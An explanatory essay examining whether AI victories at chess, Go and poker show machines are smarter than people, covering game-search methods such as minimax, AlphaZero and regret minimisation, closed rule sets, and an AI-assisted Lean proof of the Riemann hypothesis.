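# Why mastery of chess, Go and poker does not by itself show that AI is smarter than people

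## The argument from winning games to being smarter

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any human. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a chess match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs beat top players at Go in 2016 and at the main forms of poker between 2017 and 2019. Many people concluded from these results that machines had become more intelligent than people, or soon would. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, many people saw the 1997 match as a symbolic test of whether computers were catching up with the human mind.

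People rarely spell out how they get from the games to the larger conclusion. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker.
2. In people, mastery of these games is a mark of high general intelligence.
3. What marks high general intelligence in people marks it in machines too.
4. So AI is generally smarter than people.

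We call this the argument from games. Premise 1 is true if programs have won fair matches against the strongest players, over enough games that luck cannot explain the results. Premise 2 requires that the best players also tend to do well at other kinds of mental work, which the games' reputation alone does not establish. Premise 3 requires that whatever links skill at a game to other abilities in people also links them in programs. The conclusion follows only if "smarter" refers to a scale that applies to both people and machines, and if the programs that won are a fair sample of AI.

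An argument can fail and still have a true conclusion. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that a human being must be operating the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton, because it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. There was indeed a chess master inside, but the mathematician Claude Shannon called Poe's reasoning a clear non sequitur in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), since it is much easier to build a machine that wins occasionally than one that wins every time. Similarly, a flaw in the argument from games would show only that the games do not settle whether AI is smarter than people, not that people are smarter.

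### The matches

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess 3.5–2.5 over six games in May 1997, having lost to him 4–2 the year before. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reported the match game by game. On 30 January 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, finished 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied one learning method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and published the full account a year later. AlphaZero was tested against other programs because human players were no longer strong enough to compete. In July 2019 Pluribus,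 a later program by Brown and Sandholm, played six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who faced it five at a time.

All of these are specialist programs, meaning systems built or trained for one game or a small family of games. Deep Blue could not play Go, and Libratus could not play chess. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, separates one-game players such as Deep Blue from multi-game players such as DeepMind's later systems, but even AlphaZero played only three board games: chess, Go and shogi. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, is a large language model that has learned from broad data and that people use for many tasks. "AI" in the argument's conclusion covers both kinds of system, but specialist programs won the games in premise 1.

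Writers on these matches often call the programs superhuman. The word means better than the best humans at a particular task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division in this sense, and the word implies nothing about ability at any other task.

Two methods, search and self-play, recur among the winning programs. Search, the older method, involves working out the consequences of possible moves several steps ahead before choosing one. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that a chess program typically follows each line of play to some limit and then estimates how good the resulting position is. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and, according to Epstein, usually looked six to eight moves ahead, occasionally as many as twenty. In self-play, a program learns from games against copies of itself. Pluribus began by playing at random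 and kept whatever worked against earlier versions of its own strategy. AlphaGo first trained on 30 million examples of expert moves and turned to self-play once it had become strong.

### How far ahead the programs are

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by a single point over six games. The margin has since grown. After AlphaZero appeared, Kasparov wrote that a chess app on a smartphone can now be stronger than Deep Blue, and that a world championship match decides only who is the strongest human.

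Chess players express such margins in Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating is a number for playing strength, and from the ratings of two players in the same pool one can calculate the score that each should expect. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected share of the points is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

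When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and E is one half. A player who is 400 points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9% of the points. After each event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less, so ratings depend only on results and not on how a player finds good moves.

Suppose the top program is rated 3,650 on a list of chess engines and the human champion is rated 2,840 on a list of human players, a gap of 810 points. Dividing 810 by 400 gives 2.025, and 10 to the power 2.025 is about 106. The champion would therefore expect to score 1/107 of the points, or about 0.9%. Over a hundred games, that is a little less than the one point earned from two draws and ninety-eight defeats.

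The formula also gives the rating gap that corresponds to a score. Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of 6 is the expected score for a player rated about 58 points above the opponent, and AlphaGo's four wins in five would correspond to a lead of about 240 points. Five or six games are far too few to establish a rating, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gaps.

Nobody doubts that engines are stronger than people, but the 0.9% figure in the 810-point example is only a rough guide to the gap. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if every player in a pool gained 500 points overnight, all the predictions would stay the same. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to the other players in its pool and the level at which the pool began. Human ratings come from tournaments between people. Engine ratings come from matches between engines, on hardware and at time limits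 that the organisers choose, and very few serious games connect the two groups. Subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on the other is like subtracting readings from two rulers with different zero marks.

Poker needs a different measure, naturally the average gain per hand, because a single hand depends so much on the cards. Libratus won about $14.70 in chips per hand over its 120,000 hands, a margin that its developers described as statistically significant. Premise 1 is also sound for poker, at least for the forms the programs played.

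### Why chess counted as a test of mind

Premises 2 and 3 are older than the computer. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, describes how the game had come to represent the height of human intellectual achievement, requiring both patient study and sudden brilliance. In this account, people commonly took skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence, which is premise 2. That belief helps to explain why the Mechanical Turk could draw audiences across Europe for 84 years. People wondered what would be left that only a human mind could do if a machine could really play chess.

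Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on how to program a computer for chess, gives four reasons for starting with that game. Its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. Most important for the argument from games, people generally hold that skilful play requires thinking, so a successful program "will force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

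Shannon offers a choice between two responses and does not say which is right. The passage also does not compare machines with people, so a program might think, in Shannon's sense, and still be much less intelligent than a child. Shannon also expected work on chess to help with other problems, and listed possible successors such as machines that translate between languages, carry out logical deductions and orchestrate a melody. On this view, the value of a chess program lay largely in what its designers could do next with the same techniques.

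Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had worked on some of the first programs for reasoning, went further in a 1958 paper on chess. They called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger also quotes the sentence, but credits it to a later paper by Simon and William Chase.) Their reasoning was presumably that chess defeats most clever people and has no simple recipe for winning, so a machine that won would have to contain whatever clever people use. The passage combines premises 2 and 3, qualified only by "would seem".

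In 1957 Simon also confidently predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (Lowry, 2021, *When Moore's Law Killed Chess*), but it took forty. People kept expecting a champion program to have wide abilities for nearly that long, and Douglas Hofstadter still held a version of this view in 1979.

A second comparison from those years was more modest, though people often repeat it as if it made the same claim for chess as the first. In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod was running chess programs at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, which played a match by telegraph against Stanford University. Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who made the remark famous, believed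 that Kronrod had used it against physicists who resented losing computer time to a game, though McCarthy (1989) recounts this from memory and with some hesitation in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*.

The comparison with fruit flies treats chess as a way to study intelligence. McCarthy imagined a practical person in 1910 telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to work on elephants because they are more useful, and Morgan replying that flies produce a new generation in two weeks and that thousands of them fit in a bottle. Flies are also inexpensive, and what geneticists learn from them about heredity holds for other animals. Researchers would likewise use chess to find the mechanisms of thought, and finding them would matter more than winning. A program that lost most of its games could therefore still be a scientific success, and researchers might learn little from one that won every game.

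McCarthy came to think that the second of these had happened. In *AI as Sport*, a book review that appeared a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) complains that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science but "mainly" what he calls "very fast fruit flies".

The review describes human methods of thinking that were missing from later chess programs. Human players cannot examine every legal move, so they reject most of them at a glance. Early programs did the same, but they sometimes rejected good moves, and from about 1969 programmers got better results by having a fast machine examine every move. One early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Later designers gave up this method too, and their machines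 rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, consider them somewhat separately, and then ask how they interact. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. A person would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of 1997 could not search it to any depth.

McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that designers would have to compete on ideas. Ten years later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he again complained that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. But the article does not deny that they have intelligence. It treats intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, of which machines have only some, and says that programs that perform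 impressively with the few mechanisms researchers understand should count as "somewhat intelligent".

By then, people hoped that Go would be a better test. A position in Go offers up to 361 moves, and McCarthy thought it essential to divide the board into parts. In 2007 he still described Go programs as very bad players and called this a scandalous weakness that research would overcome sooner or later. AlphaGo won nine years later, and Hassabis presented Go to the public as the outstanding grand challenge for artificial intelligence. Poker became a test because players cannot see all the cards, while chess and Go have no hidden information. Brown and Sandholm (2017) argued that this made poker important because people also have to act on partial information in negotiation, finance and cybersecurity.

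## Closed rule sets: what an exactly specified game gives a machine

Chess, Go and poker each have a closed rule set, which is a complete and exact specification of a task's states, legal moves and scoring. A state in chess consists of the arrangement of the pieces and a few facts about the game so far, such as whether the king has moved and so lost the right to castle. Nothing else affects which moves are legal or who has won. Poker's rule set is also closed, even though players cannot see each other's cards, because the rules specify exactly how cards are dealt and which hand wins.

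Few tasks outside games have a closed rule set, which bears on premise 3 of the argument from games. If a closed rule set lets a machine win in ways no person could, a win may be weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

### The five parts

A closed rule set includes a fixed list of legal moves. A typical chess position allows about 35, and a Go position a few hundred at most, so a program can go through them all without missing any. Even the list of every possible chess move is short enough to build in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero assigned probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, then set those of the illegal moves to zero. The manager of a failing shop has no such list, and the best option may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

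Exact rules also make it possible to write an exact simulator, a program that takes a position and a move and produces the next position. A machine can use it to find out where a move leads without playing it, then go back and try another. Exactness matters because errors accumulate over many steps. A chess simulator is as reliable at the fortieth move as at the first, but a model that predicts each step of some process correctly 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, has only about a 67% chance (0.99 to the power 40) of getting forty steps in a row right.

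The rules also determine the result of every game. Checkmate ends a game of chess and counting settles a game of Go, so a program that learns gets a correct label for every finished game without anyone having to judge how well it did.

Losing a game uses only some electricity. The program can set up the board again, or return to the position just before its mistake, as often as its owners' budget allows. This lets it learn from moves that would be too reckless to try where failure could hurt someone.

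Finally, the rules never change, so whatever a program learns in its first game still holds in its ten-millionth. Because nobody modifies the game in tournament chess, a weakness that would matter elsewhere stays hidden. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, that systems that are very skilled at a specific task often fail when someone modifies the task even slightly.

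### Minimax, alpha-beta and Deep Blue

Most strong chess programs exploit these parts by pairing search with an evaluation function, which gives a number to each position at the end of the lookahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to the earliest days of computer chess. The usual rule for combining search and evaluation is minimax, which assumes that the machine will always pick the move that leads to the highest number and that the opponent will always pick the one that leads to the lowest.

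In a tree two moves deep, White, the machine, can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +3 and +5 to White, and the replies to B lead to positions worth +2 and +9. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. White should play A, even though the +9 position follows B.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision while evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the program has finished with A and found that it can secure +3. It turns to B, and the first reply it examines gives +2. Black can therefore hold White to +2 or less after B, whatever the other reply leads to. The program can skip that reply and evaluate only three of the four positions, because replacing the +9 with −50 or +1,000 would not change the choice.

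The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, plain minimax evaluates b^d positions. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta evaluates only 2·b^(d/2) − 1 positions when d is even. For the small tree, that formula gives 3. For chess, with 35 moves per position and a lookahead of eight moves, minimax needs about 2.25 trillion evaluations and alpha-beta about 3 million. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would take about three hours to evaluate the first number of positions and less than a fiftieth of a second to evaluate the second.

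Programs can't identify the best move before searching, so they estimate which moves are likely to be good, for instance by using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. The efficiency of alpha-beta depends critically on this ordering, as Silver and colleagues explain in their account of Stockfish, the chess program that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as material, king safety and pawn structure, each multiplied by a weight. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program first played out any pending captures. Deep Blue shared most of this design.

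Chess programs also use endgame tables, which an exact simulator makes possible when there are few enough positions. Programmers build the tables by starting from finished positions, whose scores the rules supply, and working backwards through every position that could lead to them. When only six pieces are left, and sometimes seven, the program looks up a perfect move without evaluating anything.

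Alpha-beta search can play very strong chess without the other abilities that people associate with a chess champion. It needs a list of legal moves, a simulator and an estimate of who is ahead. In Deep Blue, much of the knowledge behind that estimate came from human players.

### AlphaZero, step by step

AlphaZero did not use the human estimates. It started from random play and was given only the rules, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in their full 2018 account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

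Its central component was a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move, which served as a first guess at what to play, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which estimated the result of the game. The parameters were random at the start, so both outputs were useless at first.

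The program did not simply play the network's favourite move. It ran a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations, 800 for each move during training. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. At each position on the way, the program takes the move with the highest value of

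Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + visits).

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the network's probability for it, "visits" is the number of times the search has tried it, and "total visits" is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, used a value that starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly as visits accumulate.

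An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms compete. Suppose c is 1.25, Q runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made a total of 100 tries across three moves.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Move A has the best results so far, but the search has already visited it 80 times, so its second term is small. The next simulation goes to B, which has almost as good results and far fewer visits. Each further visit to B shrinks its second term, and if B's results are poor, the search soon returns to A. The search also visits C occasionally despite its bad results, in case the first few were misleading.

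When a simulation reaches a new position, the network supplies move probabilities and a value for it. If the game is over, the program uses the true result under the rules instead. Either way, it includes the number in the average Q of every move along the path. This averaging is an important difference from minimax, which tends to carry a neural network's largest error to the top of the tree because an overrated position looks like the best one to aim for. Silver and colleagues suggest that errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions.

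After 800 simulations the program had a visit count for every move, and in training it used those counts to choose its move. The counts are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities because they also reflect what the lookahead found.

At the end of the game, the rules gave a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position in the game then became a training example with two targets. The network's value v should have matched z, and its move probabilities p should have matched the shares of visits, written π. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce

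(z − v)² − Σ π·log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters, where the sum runs over all the moves. If the network had put a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. Had it said 0.9, the term would be 0.01. The second term is lowest when the network's probabilities agree with the search.

The improved network then guided the search in the next games, the search produced better moves, and those moves became new targets. No human opponent or teacher took part, but the program relied heavily on the rules. Silver and colleagues write that it used them to work out the positions that follow from a sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules also shaped how the program represented boards and moves.

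The scale of training was large for its time. In their 2018 account, Silver and colleagues report training a separate network for each game over 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions per game. They used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, to generate the games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train each network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

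AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go. The Go figures often quoted, 21 million games in 34 hours, come from the 2017 version of the paper. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the two versions and found that the chess and shogi figures had not changed.

Forty-four million games in nine hours is about 1,360 games per second. A person who played ten games of chess every day would need 12,000 years to play as many.

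The trained program then played Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it searched only about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero therefore won through selective search rather than brute calculation at the board. According to DeepMind's announcement, a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and traditional engines tens of millions. AlphaZero could be selective because it had played millions of games beforehand, which was possible only because it could restart the game at will and the rules determined the result every time.

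This weakens premise 3. A person becomes a strong player with a tiny fraction of that experience, so they must learn much more from each game. The ability to learn so much from so few games may well help people with other things too. A machine trained on 44 million games can reach the same strength, and go well beyond it, without that ability. It might have the ability anyway, but we can't tell from the chess results.

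### Closed does not mean small or easy

Even with exact rules, chess and Go are much harder for a computer than noughts and crosses. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp estimated that total in 2021. He drew two million positions at random and determined, with help from other programmers, whether each could arise in a real game. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about 8 × 10^28 years to look at every legal chess position once.

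The number of legal Go positions is known exactly. Tromp (2016) describes a project that had counted them for a 17 × 17 board by 2006 and then had to look for more computing power for the full 19 × 19 board. The full-board count is about 2.08 × 10^170, and a post on a Go forum, *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), gives all 171 digits. There are more than 10^125 legal Go positions for every legal chess position.

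AlphaZero cannot have won at chess by remembering what to do in each position. The 2.9 billion positions in its training are fewer than one in 10^35 of the legal ones, so once a game had left the familiar openings, almost every position was new to it. Its network had to learn, in the ordinary sense of the word, regularities that also held in positions it had never met.

Whether a problem is closed does not depend on its size. Noughts and crosses is tiny and Go is enormous, but both are closed. Choosing between two job applicants involves only two options, yet the problem is open because no simulator can run the next five years with each of them, people disagree about what would count as a good outcome, and the employer never finds out how the rejected applicant would have done.

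### MuZero, which had to learn the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, and its developers describe it as having no knowledge of the rules. At first glance, this suggests that a closed rule set may not be so important.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to restrict itself to legal moves and to recognise finished games. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in the search with a learned model. One part of the model turns the board into a list of numbers, another predicts how the list changes after a move, and a third uses the list to estimate move probabilities and a value. These numbers do not have to correspond to a real board, as long as the predictions are right. MuZero was still given the legal moves for the actual position on the board,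 but not for positions deeper in the search.

But MuZero learned its model from games that a computer ran under exact rules, and the computer could run as many as needed. For each board game, MuZero trained for a million steps of 2,048 positions each. The computer blocked illegal moves and gave every game a correct result. So chess was just as closed for MuZero as for AlphaZero, because closedness depends on the task and not on whether the program is given the rules.

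The experiments also indicate when an exact simulator matters. In Go, the researchers gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and its learned model still did as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator. They ran a similar test on 57 Atari video games, where the program had to predict what would follow from images of the screen. Extra search helped only slightly in these games and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. The researchers suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, in which case looking further ahead would mostly have compounded its errors.

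Atari games are closed too, since they are computer programs, and a machine can restart them as often as needed. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less data still used 200 million frames for each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

### Kind and wicked environments

Medical diagnosis has almost none of the five parts. A doctor can order a test, ask another question, call a colleague or wait a week, and no list contains everything that might help. Nobody has an exact simulator of a patient. The score is open to dispute, because a treatment may lengthen a life but make it worse. The result may also take years to appear. The doctor cannot return the patient to an earlier condition and try a different drug. New diseases and treatments also keep changing the task.

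Running a firm is similar. The owner may invent a product, and no rule book limits how competitors respond. Profit is an imperfect score because raising it this year can reduce it over the next decade.

AlphaZero went from random play to mastery through tens of millions of automatically scored attempts. That route is not available in medicine or business, so success along it is little evidence of how a system would do without it. AI could still be good at both, because a program can learn from millions of medical records, and general-purpose models learn from a vast amount of what people have written about both fields.

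The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction for human learning in *Educating Intuition* (2001). In a "kind" learning environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and people practise in situations like those where they will use what they have learned. In a "wicked" one, feedback is late, missing or misleading, and experience can make people more confident without making them better. One of Hogarth's examples is an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing in between, and so spread the disease. Many of the patients soon fell ill, which made the diagnoses look correct.

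Chess is closed and, in most respects, kind. An environment can have one of these properties without the other, although people often use the two words interchangeably. Weather forecasting gives kind feedback, because forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but it isn't closed, because the atmosphere has no exact simulator and can't be restarted. Even with the closed rules of chess, experience can mislead a beginner who plays only against one weak opponent and learns that unsound attacks succeed. Self-play reduces this problem for programs, because the opponent gets stronger along with the learner and starts to punish attacks that used to work.

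Hogarth's distinction concerns what can be learned from experience, while a closed rule set concerns how completely someone can specify the task. Unlike the doctor on the ward, AlphaZero had both reliable lessons from experience and a completely specified task.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics does not support the claim that success at games has no bearing on anything important. Some people make this claim in reply to the argument from games, reasoning that machines succeed only in closed worlds and that all important work is open. The examples of the doctor and the shop manager seem to support them.

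Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. Lean gives mathematics several features of chess. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof by exact rules. After each step, the software shows everything that remains to be proved. A failed attempt uses only time and computing power, and the laws of logic stay the same from one attempt to the next.

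Mathematical proof has no fixed list of useful moves. The next step might apply any theorem in the library or introduce a definition that nobody has written down before, so a program can't try every possibility the way a chess program can try all 35 moves. The final score also comes late, because a nearly complete proof may be worth nothing. For a long time this kind of work seemed far from board games. In 2018 Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaZero's developers, still spoke of it only as a hope, saying in Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that an algorithm might one day lead a mathematician through the steps to a proof.

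By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found together with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, and it came without a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

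The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, though the certification concerned the classical one.

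Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had worked with Claude for months.

The sweeping argument fails because some important work can be checked exactly and retried without penalty, and AI has succeeded at it even without a short list of moves to choose from. People can also turn an open task into a closed one by supplying the missing parts. Mathematics had no mechanical way to check proofs until people built proof checkers and translated a large body of theorems into a form that a computer can read. Programmers do something similar, less perfectly, when they write automatic tests for software.

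Even with Lean, people have to do one check that chess never requires. The kernel can confirm that the code proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had included this check in a list of four for any such proof. The other three are whether the code runs through Lean without errors, whether it ends with the announced theorem, and whether it exploits a fault in the kernel. Comparing the two meanings is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because its wording in Mathlib is short and mathematicians know the problem well. For a vague goal such as "make this firm succeed", writing the formal statement would be most of the work.

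The proof is also no evidence that skill at chess carries over to number theory. Claude is a general-purpose model, whereas AlphaZero, after 44 million games of chess, could not have read the question. Claude also did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof.

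## Perfect and hidden information: what poker adds to chess and Go

Critics of the argument from games often object that chess and Go hide nothing from the players, whereas people usually have to act without knowing the whole situation. Poker seems to meet that objection, because its players hide their cards and bluff, and programs still beat them. How much this strengthens the argument depends on how hidden cards change the task for a machine.

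A game has perfect information if every player knows everything that has happened so far whenever a decision is made. It has hidden information if a player must sometimes decide without knowing part of what has happened, such as which cards the opponent was dealt. Game theorists usually call this imperfect information.

Hidden information is different from chance. Backgammon players roll dice, but both see every roll, so the game has perfect information, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues point out in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. The board game Stratego has hidden information without chance, because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and nobody rolls or draws anything.

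| | No chance | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | chess, Go | backgammon |
| Hidden information | Stratego | poker |

Chance alone hinders search only a little, much less than hidden information does. A backgammon program can handle chance by looking at each of the 21 possible rolls of two dice and weighting the results by how likely each roll is.

### Why looking ahead is not enough

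Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret. A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose player 1 is a program that searches as a chess program does, looking one move ahead and assuming good play from then on. Good play for player 2 is to pick each option a third of the time. Against that, rock, paper and scissors each win, draw and lose equally often, so all three have a value of zero. The program may therefore play rock every time, and once player 2 notices, player 2 can win by switching to paper.

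The mistake was to give the situation after rock a fixed value. A chess position has the same value however often a player aims for it, but the value of secretly choosing rock depends on how often player 1 chooses it. A good strategy here has to be mixed, which means the player chooses at random with set probabilities.

Hidden information also makes decisions that look separate depend on each other. Suppose a poker player bets only with the best possible hand. Opponents will learn to fold whenever that player bets, so the best hand will earn very little. How to play a strong hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with a weak one. A chess program can analyse the position on the board in isolation, but Pluribus first worked out how it would act with every hand it might hold, then acted on the one it had.

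At the start of a hand of two-player Texas hold'em, a player sees only their own two cards, and the opponent may hold any of 1,225 pairs from the other fifty. The player can't tell these 1,225 states apart, so their strategy must give each action the same probability in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of states an information set.

A comparison with draughts (checkers) suggests how much harder hidden information makes a game. The smallest form of poker that people play competitively has fewer possible states than draughts, yet Bowling and colleagues note that a program first won a meaningful match against poker professionals 17 years after one first won a game against the draughts champion.

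### What an equilibrium guarantees

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for finite two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. According to the theorem, every such game has a value, which is the average amount one player can guarantee with the right mixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. The opponent also has a mixed strategy that keeps the first player from averaging more. Either player could announce the probabilities in their strategy beforehand without losing anything, as long as they kept their individual choices secret.

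These two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A poker player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players take turns as dealer so that neither has a built-in advantage.

The guarantee does not mean the strategy will win by much. Someone who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often will break even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, equilibrium players can do better than break even, because opponents can make mistakes that lose money even against a strategy that doesn't try to exploit them.

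Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. It is the average amount, beyond the value of the game, that an opponent who knew the strategy exactly could win against it. Suppose a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is a quarter of a point per game. Poker researchers express it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards.

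### Learning from regret

The leading hold'em programs found their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. "Regret" is how much more an action would have earned than the program did.

Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. The regret for each option is what that option would have scored against paper, minus the program's actual score.

| Option | Score against paper | Regret | Next probability |
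|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | +1 | 2 | 2/3 |

A rule called regret matching makes the program's next probabilities proportional to the regrets. The regrets add up to 3, so the program will play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

Regrets accumulate from game to game. If the program now plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so the next mix is 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors. An option whose total falls below zero gets no probability. The mix may keep changing widely for a long time, but if two copies of the program play each other under this rule, the average of their mixes over all the games approaches the equilibrium of one third for each option.

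For poker, the program keeps a running total for every action in every information set. After a simulated hand, it works out what the alternatives at each decision would have earned, which is the counterfactual part. It usually compares them with the average for its current mix of actions rather than with the single action it took. It can do this because it has access to both players' cards and strategies during self-play, whereas a person who folds usually never finds out what the opponent had. The method therefore relies on the exact simulator that a closed rule set provides, even though the finished program must play without seeing the other hand.

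### Bluffing as arithmetic

In a simple case of poker, a player can work out how often to bluff with a few lines of algebra, even though bluffing looks like the most human part of the game. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this case Basic Endgame. One player, the bettor, holds either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and the other player, the caller, doesn't know which. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet, in which case the caller can fold or call.

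Let the pot be p and the bet b, and let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins p + b against a bluff and loses b against a strong hand, so on average it earns

x(p + b) − (1 − x)b.

This is zero when x = b/(p + 2b). If the bet equals the pot, x is 1/3, so the caller does equally well by calling or folding when one bet in three is a bluff. With fewer bluffs the caller should always fold, and with more the caller should always call.

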